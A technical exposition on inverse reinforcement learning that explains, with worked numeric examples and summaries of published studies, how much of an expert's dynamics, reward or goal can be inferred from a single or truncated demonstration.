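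If the learner knows exactly what the expert minimises, it can calculate $b$. Suppose the cost of each step is $x^2 + ru^2$, where $r$ is the price of effort. Because the tilt halves at each step, a run that starts at tilt $x$ costs $Px^2$ in total, with $P = (1 + 0.49r)/(1 - 0.25)$. At the optimum, a small change in the command must not lower $ru^2 + P(x')^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $ru + bPx' = 0$, and substituting $u = -0.7x$ and $x' = 0.5x$ gives

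$$b = \frac{1.4\,r}{P} = \frac{1.05\,r}{1 + 0.49\,r}.$$

For $r = 1.79$, this gives $b = 1$ and then $a = 1.2$. A recording with no variation has therefore determined the dynamics, but only because the learner knew $r$. If it wrongly assumes $r = 0.3$, it gets $b = 0.27$ and $a = 0.69$. The error does no harm while the learner keeps the same aim, because $u = -0.7x$ is also optimal for the wrong values of $a$, $b$ and $r$. But if the learner is given a new aim, such as bringing the pole upright in one step regardless of effort, it applies $u = -2.52x$, which multiplies the tilt by about −1.3 at every step.

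Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, try to infer the reward and the dynamics together. They maximise

$$\sum_t \big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; R, T_A) + \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $T$ the real dynamics and $T_A$ the dynamics that the expert believes in. The second term counts transitions in the usual way. The first also depends on actions the expert did not take, because the policy compares their expected returns. In their test, an agent crosses a map where moves succeed 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. If the agent goes a long way round a forest, its choice suggests that moves in the forest often fail, even if the recording contains few of them.

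The detour has another possible explanation. Suppose the way through takes three moves, each of which costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was. The expected cost is $3c/p$. If the way round costs 8, a sensible agent takes it whenever $c/p$ exceeds about 2.7. Low-cost moves that usually fail ($c = 1$, $p = 0.3$) and high-cost moves that always succeed ($c = 3$, $p = 1$) both explain the detour. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same ambiguity in general. Fitting reward and dynamics together raises the reward for what the expert did and also distorts the estimated dynamics so that the expert's actions seem to lead to better states. Without a constraint on both, truly high reward can't be distinguished from over-optimistic dynamics.

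Herman and colleagues obtained better estimates, and needed fewer demonstrations, than two methods that learned the dynamics only from the recorded transitions. But their setting limited the ambiguity because the reward had only two unknown weights, all forest cells shared the same dynamics, and the learner correctly assumed that the expert's beliefs were accurate.

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, normally assume that the reward is known and turn the expert's competence into strict inequalities. In each state, the actions the expert used must have expected returns within $\epsilon$ of one another, and all other actions must be worse by at least $\epsilon$. For example, suppose a successful grasp is worth 10 points, a failed one is worth 0, and $\epsilon = 1$. If gripping a cup from the side works 90% of the time and the expert never grips it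 from above, then the grip from above can be worth at most 8 points. Its probability of success could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.8.

Because many different dynamics can satisfy the inequalities, Benac and colleagues propose two methods. Inverse Transition Learning (ITL) finds the dynamics that match the observed frequencies most closely while satisfying the inequalities. Its Bayesian version (BITL) samples many dynamics that satisfy the inequalities, which shows how uncertain the answer is. Benac and colleagues tested both methods on a grid of 25 states and on ten random worlds of 15 states, then changed the reward to see whether the learned dynamics still led to good decisions. The table gives the share of states where the resulting policy chose an acceptable action.

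| Method | Grid, original reward | Grid, new reward | Random worlds, original reward | Random worlds, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting transitions | 37% | 39% | 43% | 46% |
| Likelihood of Herman and colleagues | 65% | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| ITL | 65% | 51% | 76% | 50% |
| BITL | 78% | 64% | 75% | 38% |

The gains are large for the original reward but much less reliable for a new one. In the random worlds, BITL did worse than simple counting once the reward changed. ITL reduced the total error in the estimated transition probabilities by only 3% on the grid and 8% in the random worlds. As in the pole example with the wrong penalty on effort, inaccurate dynamics can still make the expert's behaviour optimal. Benac and colleagues report that on intensive-care records ITL chose an acceptable treatment in every state, compared with 52% for counting. The inequalities require agreement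 with the clinicians in every recorded state, so this score is weak evidence that the dynamics are right.

Benac and colleagues' method is harder to justify with a single run. It treats the actions in the data as the only acceptable ones, and their test data contained several samples of every acceptable action in each state it covered. A single run usually contains one action per state, so the method would classify equally good alternatives as bad.

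How far choices could determine the dynamics in principle depends on the number of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, and whose chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. They ask its policy to choose between pairs of incompatible goals, and each choice indicates which goal is more likely to succeed. From the choices they recover every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

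$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$ and $n = 201$ this is 0.05. If the agent is only good at goals for the next step, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random. The result needs a policy that one can query with many goals, whereas a recording shows the expert's choices for one. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) is closer to that situation because it concerns which individual transitions one can recover from competence on a limited set of goals.

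### When the expert is mistaken

An expert acts on its beliefs about the dynamics, so inference from its choices recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. Suppose the person balancing the pole wants it upright in one step but thinks commands are 1.71 times as strong as they are. The person would then choose the command $-1.2x/1.71 = -0.7x$, which is the rule in the recording. A learner that knows the aim and assumes the person's beliefs are correct needs $a - 0.7b = 0$ to explain the choice and $a - 0.7b = 0.5$ to explain the motion, and no values of $a$ and $b$ satisfy both. A learner that doesn't know the aim can remove the contradiction by wrongly inferring that the person also wanted to limit effort.

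Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate the beliefs separately. They start with tasks whose rewards they know and look for the dynamics that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. The real dynamics are known or come from other data. In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning recovered the reward when it used the estimated beliefs, but not when it assumed that the simulated user's beliefs were correct.

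Reddy and colleagues also explain why one task is not enough to infer what a person believes about the dynamics. With a single known reward, anything the person did is consistent with believing that every action leads straight to the goal. They avoid this problem by using several tasks, assuming that the person's beliefs resemble the real dynamics, or doing both. With one run of one task, only the assumption is available.

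In a study by Reddy and colleagues, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft with three thrusters, with nine possible landing sites. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then translated each command into one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, and landings succeeded significantly more often. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that mistaken beliefs explained much of the poor play, but the estimated models had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues say that larger ones would need stronger constraints.

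Even a well-informed expert misleads a learner that has the wrong reward. In the grasping example, suppose gripping from above works 95% of the time but takes longer, which carries a penalty of 3 points. It is then worth 6.5 points, against 9 for the side grip, and the expert is right to avoid it. A learner that doesn't know about the penalty concludes that gripping from above works at most 80% of the time. It would draw the same wrong conclusion if the expert had never thought of gripping from above. Trying the avoided action once, if that is safe, is a useful check before relying on such an inference.

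### Why a backward model depends on who collected the data

As noted earlier, a backward model mixes the dynamics with the data collector's habits, through the frequency $\rho(s,a)$ of each state and action in the data. The probability that a randomly chosen recorded step starts with $(s,a)$ and ends in $s'$ is $\rho(s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,a)$. Dividing by the probability of ending in $s'$ from anywhere gives Bayes' rule in full:

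$$p(s,a \mid s') = \frac{T(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} T(s' \mid \tilde s,\tilde a)\,\rho(\tilde s,\tilde a)}.$$

Suppose states A and B each allow only one action. A's action always leads to C, and B's leads to C half the time. Two people each record 100 steps from these states.

| | Steps from A | Steps from B | Arrivals at C from A | Arrivals at C from B | Probability that C came from A |
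|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits A and B equally | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 2/3 |
| Visits B four times as often | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 1/3 |

The dynamics are the same in both rows, but the more likely predecessor under the backward model is A in one row and B in the other. Each result is correct for the data it is based on.

A learner that knows the visit frequencies can convert one answer into the other. The odds of A against B are the ratio of their transition probabilities, 2, multiplied by the ratio of their visit frequencies. That gives odds of 2 to 1 for the first person and 1 to 2 for the second. The same correction matters when a robot trains a backward model on its own practice. Its visit frequencies change as its policy improves, so the model goes out of date even though the physics stays the same.

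Reweighting can't supply predecessors that are missing from the data. A backward model trained only on the pole recording learns that a tilt of 5 degrees follows a tilt of 10 and a command of −7. But any tilt $x$ and command $u$ with $1.2x + u = 5$ lead to the same state, including an upright pole and a command of 5. A learner needs these other predecessors to find new ways into the demonstrated path, so it has to train the backward model on data from outside the expert's run.

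## How much of the reward a segment of the run determines

A learner that knows the dynamics can predict what any command would do, but it still has to work out which outcomes the expert wanted. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even the expert's entire policy doesn't fully determine the reward. A recording that stops early adds to the ambiguity, because the expert may have accepted lower reward for a benefit that came after the recording ended.

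### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximises it. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the best policy if the run never ends or always has the same length, but it can if the expert can finish early. A robot that loses one point per second scores higher by finishing with the cup sooner, and adding one point per second removes that advantage.

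A less obvious change is potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward $R$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and $R$ gives 10 points when the cup reaches the shelf. Let the potential be 6 while the gripper holds the cup and 0 otherwise. The new reward gives 6 points for the grasp, 4 for the placement, and −6 for putting the cup back on the table. If the potential while holding the cup is −6 instead, the grasp gives −6 and the placement gives 16. Any run that starts and ends with an empty gripper has the same total under all three rewards, so the same behaviour is best under all three, even though the grasp itself earns nothing under $R$, a positive reward under the second and a negative reward under the third.

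This works because the added terms cancel in pairs. Over $L$ steps they sum to

$$\gamma^L\,\Phi(s_L) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The expert can't change the starting state $s_0$, and in an endless run $\gamma^L$ shrinks to zero. But in a segment that stops at $s_L$, the first term remains.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much a policy leaves open when the expert picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, as in the model described earlier, and the learner knows $\beta$ and the dynamics. Their version of $Q$ includes a bonus for varied choices. For any function $v(s)$, exactly one reward produces the expert's policy $\pi$ and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

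$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The policy determines the first term, and $v$ is free. In a task with 50 states and four actions, the reward has 200 unknown values. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy provides only 150 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state.

For example, let $\beta = 1$ and suppose the expert grips the cup from the side 88% of the time and from above 12% of the time. The logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, so the side grip earns about 2 points more in total. The policy doesn't show whether those points come immediately or later, through a better position for the lift.

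An expert who always takes the best action reveals even less, because the learner sees which action is best but not by how much. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can then choose any new value function and lower the rewards of the rejected actions by any amount. The resulting rewards agree on the best policy but may rank the other policies differently.

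### When the ambiguity shrinks

Observing a second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can separate immediate reward from later reward. Suppose the side grip brings an extra reward of $x$ immediately and $y$ one step later. An expert with $\gamma = 0.9$ chooses it 88% of the time, which gives $x + 0.9y = 2$. Another with $\gamma = 0.5$ chooses it 77% of the time, which gives $x + 0.5y = 1.2$. Therefore $y = 2$ and $x = 0.2$, so almost all of the advantage comes one step later.

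Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the policies of two experts with the same reward determine that reward up to a constant if the experts' discount factors or environments differ enough. Each expert has its own unknown value for every state, so there are $2|S|$ unknowns, and comparing the two policies gives one equation for every state and action. If the experts' discount factors and environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the recovered reward.

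A deadline can have a similar effect. At the last step of a run, only the immediate reward and the value of the final state matter, while earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Cao and colleagues show that changes in the policy as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward function is the same at every step, the learner knows the value of the final state, and the available actions lead to sufficiently different sequences of states. In a task without randomness, it is enough that the expert can wait in the starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, and that the run lasts at least $d + 1$ steps. A log that stops early lacks the last decisions and the value of the final state.

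These results require the expert's choice probabilities. To estimate them, a learner needs many short runs or one very long run that keeps returning to every state. With one run, the results describe the best any method could do without further assumptions about the reward.

### When the remaining ambiguity matters

The ambiguity can be harmless if the learner stays in the expert's environment. Skalse and Abate show that if the expert chooses at random in the way described above, all rewards consistent with its policy rank all policies in the same order. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the learner uses the reward in a different environment.

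Suppose a grip holds with probability 0.8 and slips with probability 0.2. A reward of 10 for holding and 0 for slipping is worth 8 on average. So is a reward of 8 for either outcome, and so is a reward of 1,010 for holding and −4,000 for slipping. Because the three averages are equal, we can't use the expert's behaviour to distinguish between them. If a new gripper slips 19% of the time, the first reward is worth 8.1 on average, the second 8 and the third 58.1. If it slips 21% of the time, the third is worth −42.1.

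Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the dynamics, however small. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1. In the new environment, two rewards consistent with the expert's policy can be at distance 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes in any environment where actions make a difference. A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor also loses its guarantee, but a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the reward. These are worst-case results, and the worst cases include rewards as strange as the third one above, so a learner with good reason to exclude such rewards is in a better position.

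Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask how much the ambiguity costs in a particular use. Most existing methods pick one reward from those that fit the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead keep the whole set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards that fit and choose the output $x$ that does best in the worst case:

$$\min_x \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathcal{L}(R, x),$$

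where $\mathcal{L}(R,x)$ is the loss from using $x$ if $R$ is the true reward. The value of this expression shows how uninformative the data are for that use. In the cup example, suppose the learner knows that a finished run is worth 10 points and that the potential of holding the cup lies between −6 and 6. It can then predict the value of a finished run with no error. But if someone asks what the grasp was worth in itself, the best answer is 0, and it could be wrong by 6 points. The same recording can therefore be sufficient for one purpose and almost useless for another. The minimisation is not always easy to carry out, and the algorithm that Lazzati and Metelli provide is for comparing two given policies.

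### What a cut adds

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who buys a gym membership, exercises and then enjoys the benefits. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home has a reward of 0. A recording that stops after the exercise has a total reward of −17 and omits the later reward of 30. A learner that treats the end of the recording as the end of the task would have to conclude that the person likes exercising or paying for a membership.

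To avoid this mistake, the learner can write the return as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;+\; \gamma^L\, V(s_L),$$

where $V(s_L)$ is the value of continuing from the last observed state. If the state contains everything that affects the future, this one term covers all that happens after the cut. Without discounting, the gym example makes sense as soon as $V(s_L)$ is at least 17. However, the person's choices would also make sense if the exercise cost only 2 points and the last state were worth 4. To explain why the expert didn't act differently, the learner also has to consider $V$ at the states where other actions would have led.

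A log that begins late does not cause this difficulty. If a whole run is optimal, the rest of the run from any later state is also optimal, so the learner can treat the first recorded state as a new start, though it has less data.

### The recovery matrix

When states and commands are continuous, the learner can test whether a slight change in a command would have lowered the expert's cost. This test needs only the slope of the future cost near the recorded run, which is one number for each state variable. Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) use this in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* to infer a cost from part of a single run.

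Let $x_k$ be the state at step $k$, with $n$ variables, and $u_k$ the command that led to it, with $m$ variables. The known dynamics are $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_{k+1})$. Jin and colleagues assume that the expert minimises a weighted sum of $r$ features,

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \omega^\top \phi(x_k,u_k),$$

where $T$ is the last step of the full run. The vector $\phi$ contains quantities such as squared tilt or squared effort, and $\omega$ contains their unknown weights. The learner observes $l$ steps, from $k = t$ to $k = t + l - 1$.

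The costate $\lambda_k$ is the slope of the cost from step $k$ onwards with respect to $x_k$. If the run is optimal, two conditions hold at every step:

$$\lambda_k = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\omega + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_{k+1}, \qquad 0 = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial u_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\omega + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_k .$$

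Under the first condition, a change in the state affects the cost of the current step and, through the dynamics, the cost of later steps. The second condition requires that the direct effect of a small change in the command on the cost cancel its effect through the state.

Take the pole balanced on end from the previous section, this time with known dynamics, so that the next tilt is 1.2 times the present tilt plus the command. The recording contains two steps. A command of −7 led to a tilt of 5 degrees, and a command of −3.5 led to a tilt of 2.5. Let $\omega_1$ be the weight of the squared tilt and $\omega_2$ the weight of the squared command. The conditions become

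$$\lambda_k = 2\omega_1 x_k + 1.2\,\lambda_{k+1}, \qquad 0 = 2\omega_2 u_k + \lambda_k .$$

The costate $\lambda_3$ belongs to the first state after the cut, so it stays unknown. Working backwards from it gives $\lambda_2 = 5\omega_1 + 1.2\lambda_3$ and then $\lambda_1 = 16\omega_1 + 1.44\lambda_3$. Substituting these into the conditions for the two commands gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} 16 & -14 & 1.44 \\ 5 & -7 & 1.2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \omega_1 \\ \omega_2 \\ \lambda_3 \end{bmatrix} = 0 .$$

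Subtracting 1.2 times the second row from the first eliminates $\lambda_3$ and leaves $10\omega_1 = 5.6\,\omega_2$. The relative weight on effort, $\omega_2/\omega_1$, is therefore 1.79. The learner in the previous section needed to know this ratio in advance to calculate the dynamics. Here the learner knows the dynamics and calculates the ratio from two steps, without seeing how the run ended.

To see why the ending doesn't matter, suppose the expert had sent −6.9 instead of −7. The tilt would have been 5.1 degrees, and a second command of −3.62 would have brought it back to 2.5. The two runs are identical from then on, so the part after the cut adds the same amount to both totals. To first order, the change adds 1.0 to the sum of squared tilts and subtracts 0.56 from the sum of squared commands. If the expert is optimal, such a small change must leave the weighted total the same, so the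 weight on squared commands relative to squared tilts is $1/0.56 = 1.79$.

In general, the same substitution produces

$$H \begin{bmatrix} \omega \\ \lambda_{t+l} \end{bmatrix} = 0,$$

where the recovery matrix $H$ has one row for each observed command variable, $ml$ in all, and $r + n$ columns. The true weights and costate always solve this equation, and so does any multiple of them. If the features include everything the expert cares about, the rank of $H$ is therefore at most $r + n - 1$. When it reaches that number, there is only one solution up to scale, and the segment determines the weights. The rank can't exceed the number of rows, so the segment must have at least

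$$l_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{r+n-1}{m} \right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Counting detours gives the same number. A segment contains $ml$ adjustable commands, and rejoining the recorded run uses up $n$ of them. The remaining $ml - n$ detours have to supply $r - 1$ equations, because the overall scale of the weights is free. A run with a gap in the middle could be treated similarly, with shared weights and a separate unknown costate at the end of each visible stretch.

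The learner gets a unique answer from squared tilt and squared command only because it assumes that the cost depends on nothing else, which rules out potential shaping. Suppose the feature list for the pole also contained the product of tilt and command. The learner could then write the change in squared tilt at each step as a weighted sum of the features. Adding this change to the cost is a form of potential shaping, so the new cost would fit the segment equally well, and the rank would stop at 2 when 3 is necessary. Observing more steps before the end of the run wouldn't raise the rank.

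### The cost of ignoring what comes next

Older methods apply the same conditions but omit the unknown costate at the cut, as if nothing after the cut affected the cost. In the pole example, setting that costate to zero and calculating the weight on effort from the first command alone shows the resulting error.

| Steps recorded | Inferred price of effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.40 |
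| 5 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.77 |
| Whole run | 1.79 |

The expert's effort keeps the pole closer to upright for the rest of the run. A learner that counts only part of this benefit infers too small a penalty on effort.

Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated linear system,

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} x_k + \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix} u_{k+1}.$$

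The expert minimises a weighted sum of the two squared state variables and the squared command over 100 steps, with weights in the ratio 3 : 5 : 1. With $r = 3$ squared terms, $n = 2$ state variables and $m = 1$ command, a segment must have at least $(3+2-1)/1 = 4$ steps. Jin and colleagues started the segment at five different points and extended it one step at a time.

| Start of segment | With the unknown costate | Without it |
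|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Correct after about 20 steps | Correct after 25 steps |
| Step 3 | Correct after about 20 steps | Correct after 60 steps |
| Steps 6, 54 and 84 | Correct after about 20 steps or fewer | Wrong until the segment reached the end of the run |

The older methods gave weights of 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 from the later starts, while the true weights were 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169. The negative weight would mean that the expert wanted the second state variable to be far from zero.

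The starting point matters so much because of how the motion decays. Under the optimal commands, the motion is a mixture of two patterns. One shrinks by a factor of about 53 at every step and has almost vanished after a few steps, while the other shrinks by only about a fifth per step. The learner needs both patterns, because determining the ratios of three weights requires two independent equations and each pattern supplies one.

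The success from late starts is also less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the simulation having no sensor noise. By step 54, the motion has shrunk to a few millionths of its original size, and by step 84 to a few billionths. A computer can use differences this small in a simulation, but no instrument could detect them. On a real system, a late segment of this run would be almost entirely noise.

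### Noise and extra features

With noisy data, the equation $H[\omega;\lambda] = 0$ has no exact solution other than zero, and the rank test doesn't work as stated. Jin and colleagues instead use the singular values of $H$, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A single solution corresponds to one singular value near zero with the others clearly larger. Their algorithm adds steps until the second-smallest singular value is at least 100 times the smallest, then picks the weights that come closest to solving the equation, scaled to add up to 1.

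They tested this on a simulated two-joint robot arm that completed a motion in one second, or 2,000 steps. The expert minimised 0.6 times the squared torque at the first joint plus 0.4 times the squared torque at the second. Other candidate features, such as cubed torques, were irrelevant. The results are averages over almost all possible starting points.

| Candidate features | Noise (standard deviation) | Theoretical minimum steps | Average steps used | Average error in the weights |
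|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00001 | 3 | 65 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 3 | 101 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3 | 289 | 0.10% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 4 | 244 | 0.22% |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 5 | 414 | 0.32% |

The error did not grow with the noise because the algorithm used longer segments when there was more noise. Even with the most noise, it needed only about a seventh of the run, but that was almost a hundred times the theoretical minimum. The minimum can rule out segments that are too short, but it is a poor guide to how much recording a real system needs. The noise was also mild. For a joint angle in radians, 0.001 is about 0.06 degrees, which is plausible for a sensor in the joint but too small for a camera watching a person's arm.

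In the pole example, a sensor error distorts the estimate from a short segment more when the segment starts later. The weight on effort is the first tilt divided by 2.8, a number that comes from the two commands. If the sensor reads 5.1 degrees instead of 5, the estimated weight is 1.82 instead of 1.79. Five steps later, every tilt and command is 32 times smaller, and the same error of 0.1 degrees gives an estimate of 2.93. A segment in which the pole already stands upright determines nothing about the reward, because every entry in the weight columns is zero.

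### What the method takes for granted

The calculation needs the right dynamics. The alternative pair from the previous section, $a = -0.2$ and $b = -1$, fits the pole recording exactly but gives an effort penalty of −0.65, as if the expert were rewarded for effort. The implausible sign is a useful warning here, but other wrong dynamics give a wrong penalty that looks reasonable.

The list of features must include everything the expert cares about. If something is missing, a longer segment may raise the rank to $r + n$, meaning that no choice of weights explains the data. With perfect data, full rank would therefore indicate a missing feature, but noise also produces full rank. Making the list longer to be safe has its own drawback, as the arm experiment shows, and may add features that can substitute for one another, in which case the rank never reaches the required value.

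The conditions require only a local optimum, so the expert's route doesn't have to be the best one, as long as no small change would have improved it. The conditions don't account for hard limits. If the arm grazes the edge of the shelf, a small detour in one direction is impossible, so we can't infer anything about the weights from the expert not taking it.

People also make small mistakes, which greatly affect the reward inferred from a short segment. If the person balancing the pole sends −3 instead of −3.5 as the second command, the inferred penalty weight falls from 1.79 to 1.47. With −4, it rises to 2.27. Independent mistakes average out over longer segments, but a consistent habit that the model leaves out does not.

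Inconsistent discounting is one such habit, which the gym example illustrates. Research on human behaviour suggests that people often weight a reward $t$ steps away by something like $1/(1+kt)$ rather than $\gamma^t$. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the outset, so the person buys the membership. When it is time to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the person may go home instead. A learner that assumes ordinary discounting would have to infer that buying a membership was worthwhile in itself. Skalse and Abate show that when people discount in this way, their behaviour alone generally doesn't determine enough of the reward to identify the optimal policy, even with unlimited data.

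## Inferring the aim from an unfinished run or a single observed state

The recovery matrix lets the expert's weights take any value, so a segment has to vary a good deal before it determines them. A learner can use a less varied segment if it already has a short list of aims the expert might have. Suppose a log stops while the arm is still carrying the cup, which can only be going to the shelf or the sink. The learner then has two explanations to compare, and a few steps may be enough to favour one.

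### Comparing candidate goals

Let $P(g)$ be the probability of goal $g$ before the learner looks at the recording. Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

$$P(g \mid \text{run}) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability that an expert with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The dynamics multiply the result for every goal by the same factor and cancel out, but the learner still needs them to calculate $\pi$. The usual assumption is again that the expert picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$.

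Suppose the arm can either rise or stay level at each step. If the cup is going to the shelf, rising is worth 1.39 points more than staying level, and with $\beta = 1$ the expert rises with probability 0.8. If the cup is going to the sink, both moves are equally good and the expert rises with probability 0.5. The arm rises in all three logged steps, which has probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$ under the first goal and $0.5^3 = 0.125$ under the second. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the shelf now has probability $0.512/(0.512+0.125) \approx 0.80$ and the sink 0.20.

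Steps taken before the routes divide don't change these probabilities. If the routes to the shelf and the sink begin with the same ten steps, each of those steps is equally probable under both goals, so observing them doesn't help the learner tell which goal the expert has.

The answer depends on the prior as well as the motion. If people in this kitchen take nine out of ten cups to the sink, the same three steps raise the probability of the shelf only from 0.10 to 0.31. The expert's assumed consistency matters less here, since doubling $\beta$ moves the answer only from 0.80 to 0.87. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reduces the ambiguity of short paths by also using earlier runs by the same agent, which in effect improves the prior. When only one run is available, the prior has to come from another source.

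*Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) cut episodes of everyday behaviour short and had a program infer the person's goal. The program was right in 67.2% of cases after a quarter of the episode and in 81.4% after three quarters. After a quarter, a simple classifier that received only the names of the observed actions did about as well, so the other data added almost nothing at that point. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model inferred which arrangement of blocks somebody was building. When the record showed only that one block had been put down, the model rated all the candidate arrangements equally likely. In another case, the record contained three actions that put one block on a second and a third on top, which matched one candidate directly.

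All of this assumes that the true goal is on the list. If the person is taking the cup to a guest, the probabilities of the shelf and the sink still add up to 1, and the learner may become confident in one of them. *AutoToM* (2025) has a language model propose the candidates from a description of the situation, which makes an omission less likely but doesn't rule it out. Its instructions allow goals as broad as wanting to help others, which would be hard to turn into probabilities for arm movements.

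### When the path is misleading

A person may not reach the goal that the first part of their path clearly indicates. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She discounts future rewards in the inconsistent way described earlier, so the doughnuts become irresistible only when she is close to them. If the recording stopped just before the shop, a learner would correctly infer that she intended to go to the café but wrongly predict that she would eat there.

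Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences, beliefs and discounting together. In one test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a version without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The agent's preference therefore remained uncertain even after three complete runs.

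A single run leaves more doubt about the aim. Suppose Beth reaches the same café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have set out for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain such paths, they rated temptation highest, but they had already seen the agent go to the café twice and knew its beliefs were accurate.

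A demonstration may also lack an ending because the demonstrator fails. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-old children can infer an aim that they never see achieved. Forty children, in four groups of ten, received five unfamiliar objects, such as a dumbbell that came apart. One group first watched an adult perform the intended act with each object, and another watched three failed attempts, such as the adult's hand slipping off the dumbbell. In one control group, the adult handled the objects without attempting the act, and in the other, the adult gave no demonstration. Children who had seen only failures performed 4.0 of the five intended acts on average, compared with 3.8 after successful demonstrations and 1.0 and 1.2 in the control groups. In a second experiment with 60 children, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart after a person had failed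 to do so, but only 10% did after a mechanical device had made similar movements, so the movements alone were not enough to prompt most children to do it. The failures were also unusually informative because they went wrong in different directions, which ruled out more aims than a single miss would have. When the adult tried to press a button with a stick, for example, the stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high.

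### What a single state reveals

In the extreme case, the learner sees only a single state, like the household robot that sees six cups on a shelf with their handles to the right. If each handle were equally likely to point left or right, the chance of all six pointing right would be 1 in 64, so the arrangement is probably not an accident. But it may not have been intended either, because a right-handed person who puts down every cup with the same movement would leave the handles this way without caring about them. Dust on the shelf is even weaker evidence of a preference, because it settles without anyone's help. The robot has to know what happens when nobody acts to recognize this difference between the cups and the dust.

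In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

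How strong the evidence is that Alice cares about the vase depends on what else she could have done. Say three equally short routes cross the room and one of them goes through the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route with probability 1/3. Two of the routes leave the vase intact, so the observed state has probability 2/3. If she does care, its probability is close to 1. With equal priors, one crossing that leaves the vase intact makes it 60% likely that she cares. After ten such crossings, the probability that she would have missed the vase every time without caring about it is only $(2/3)^{10} \approx 0.017$, and the probability that she cares rises to 98%.

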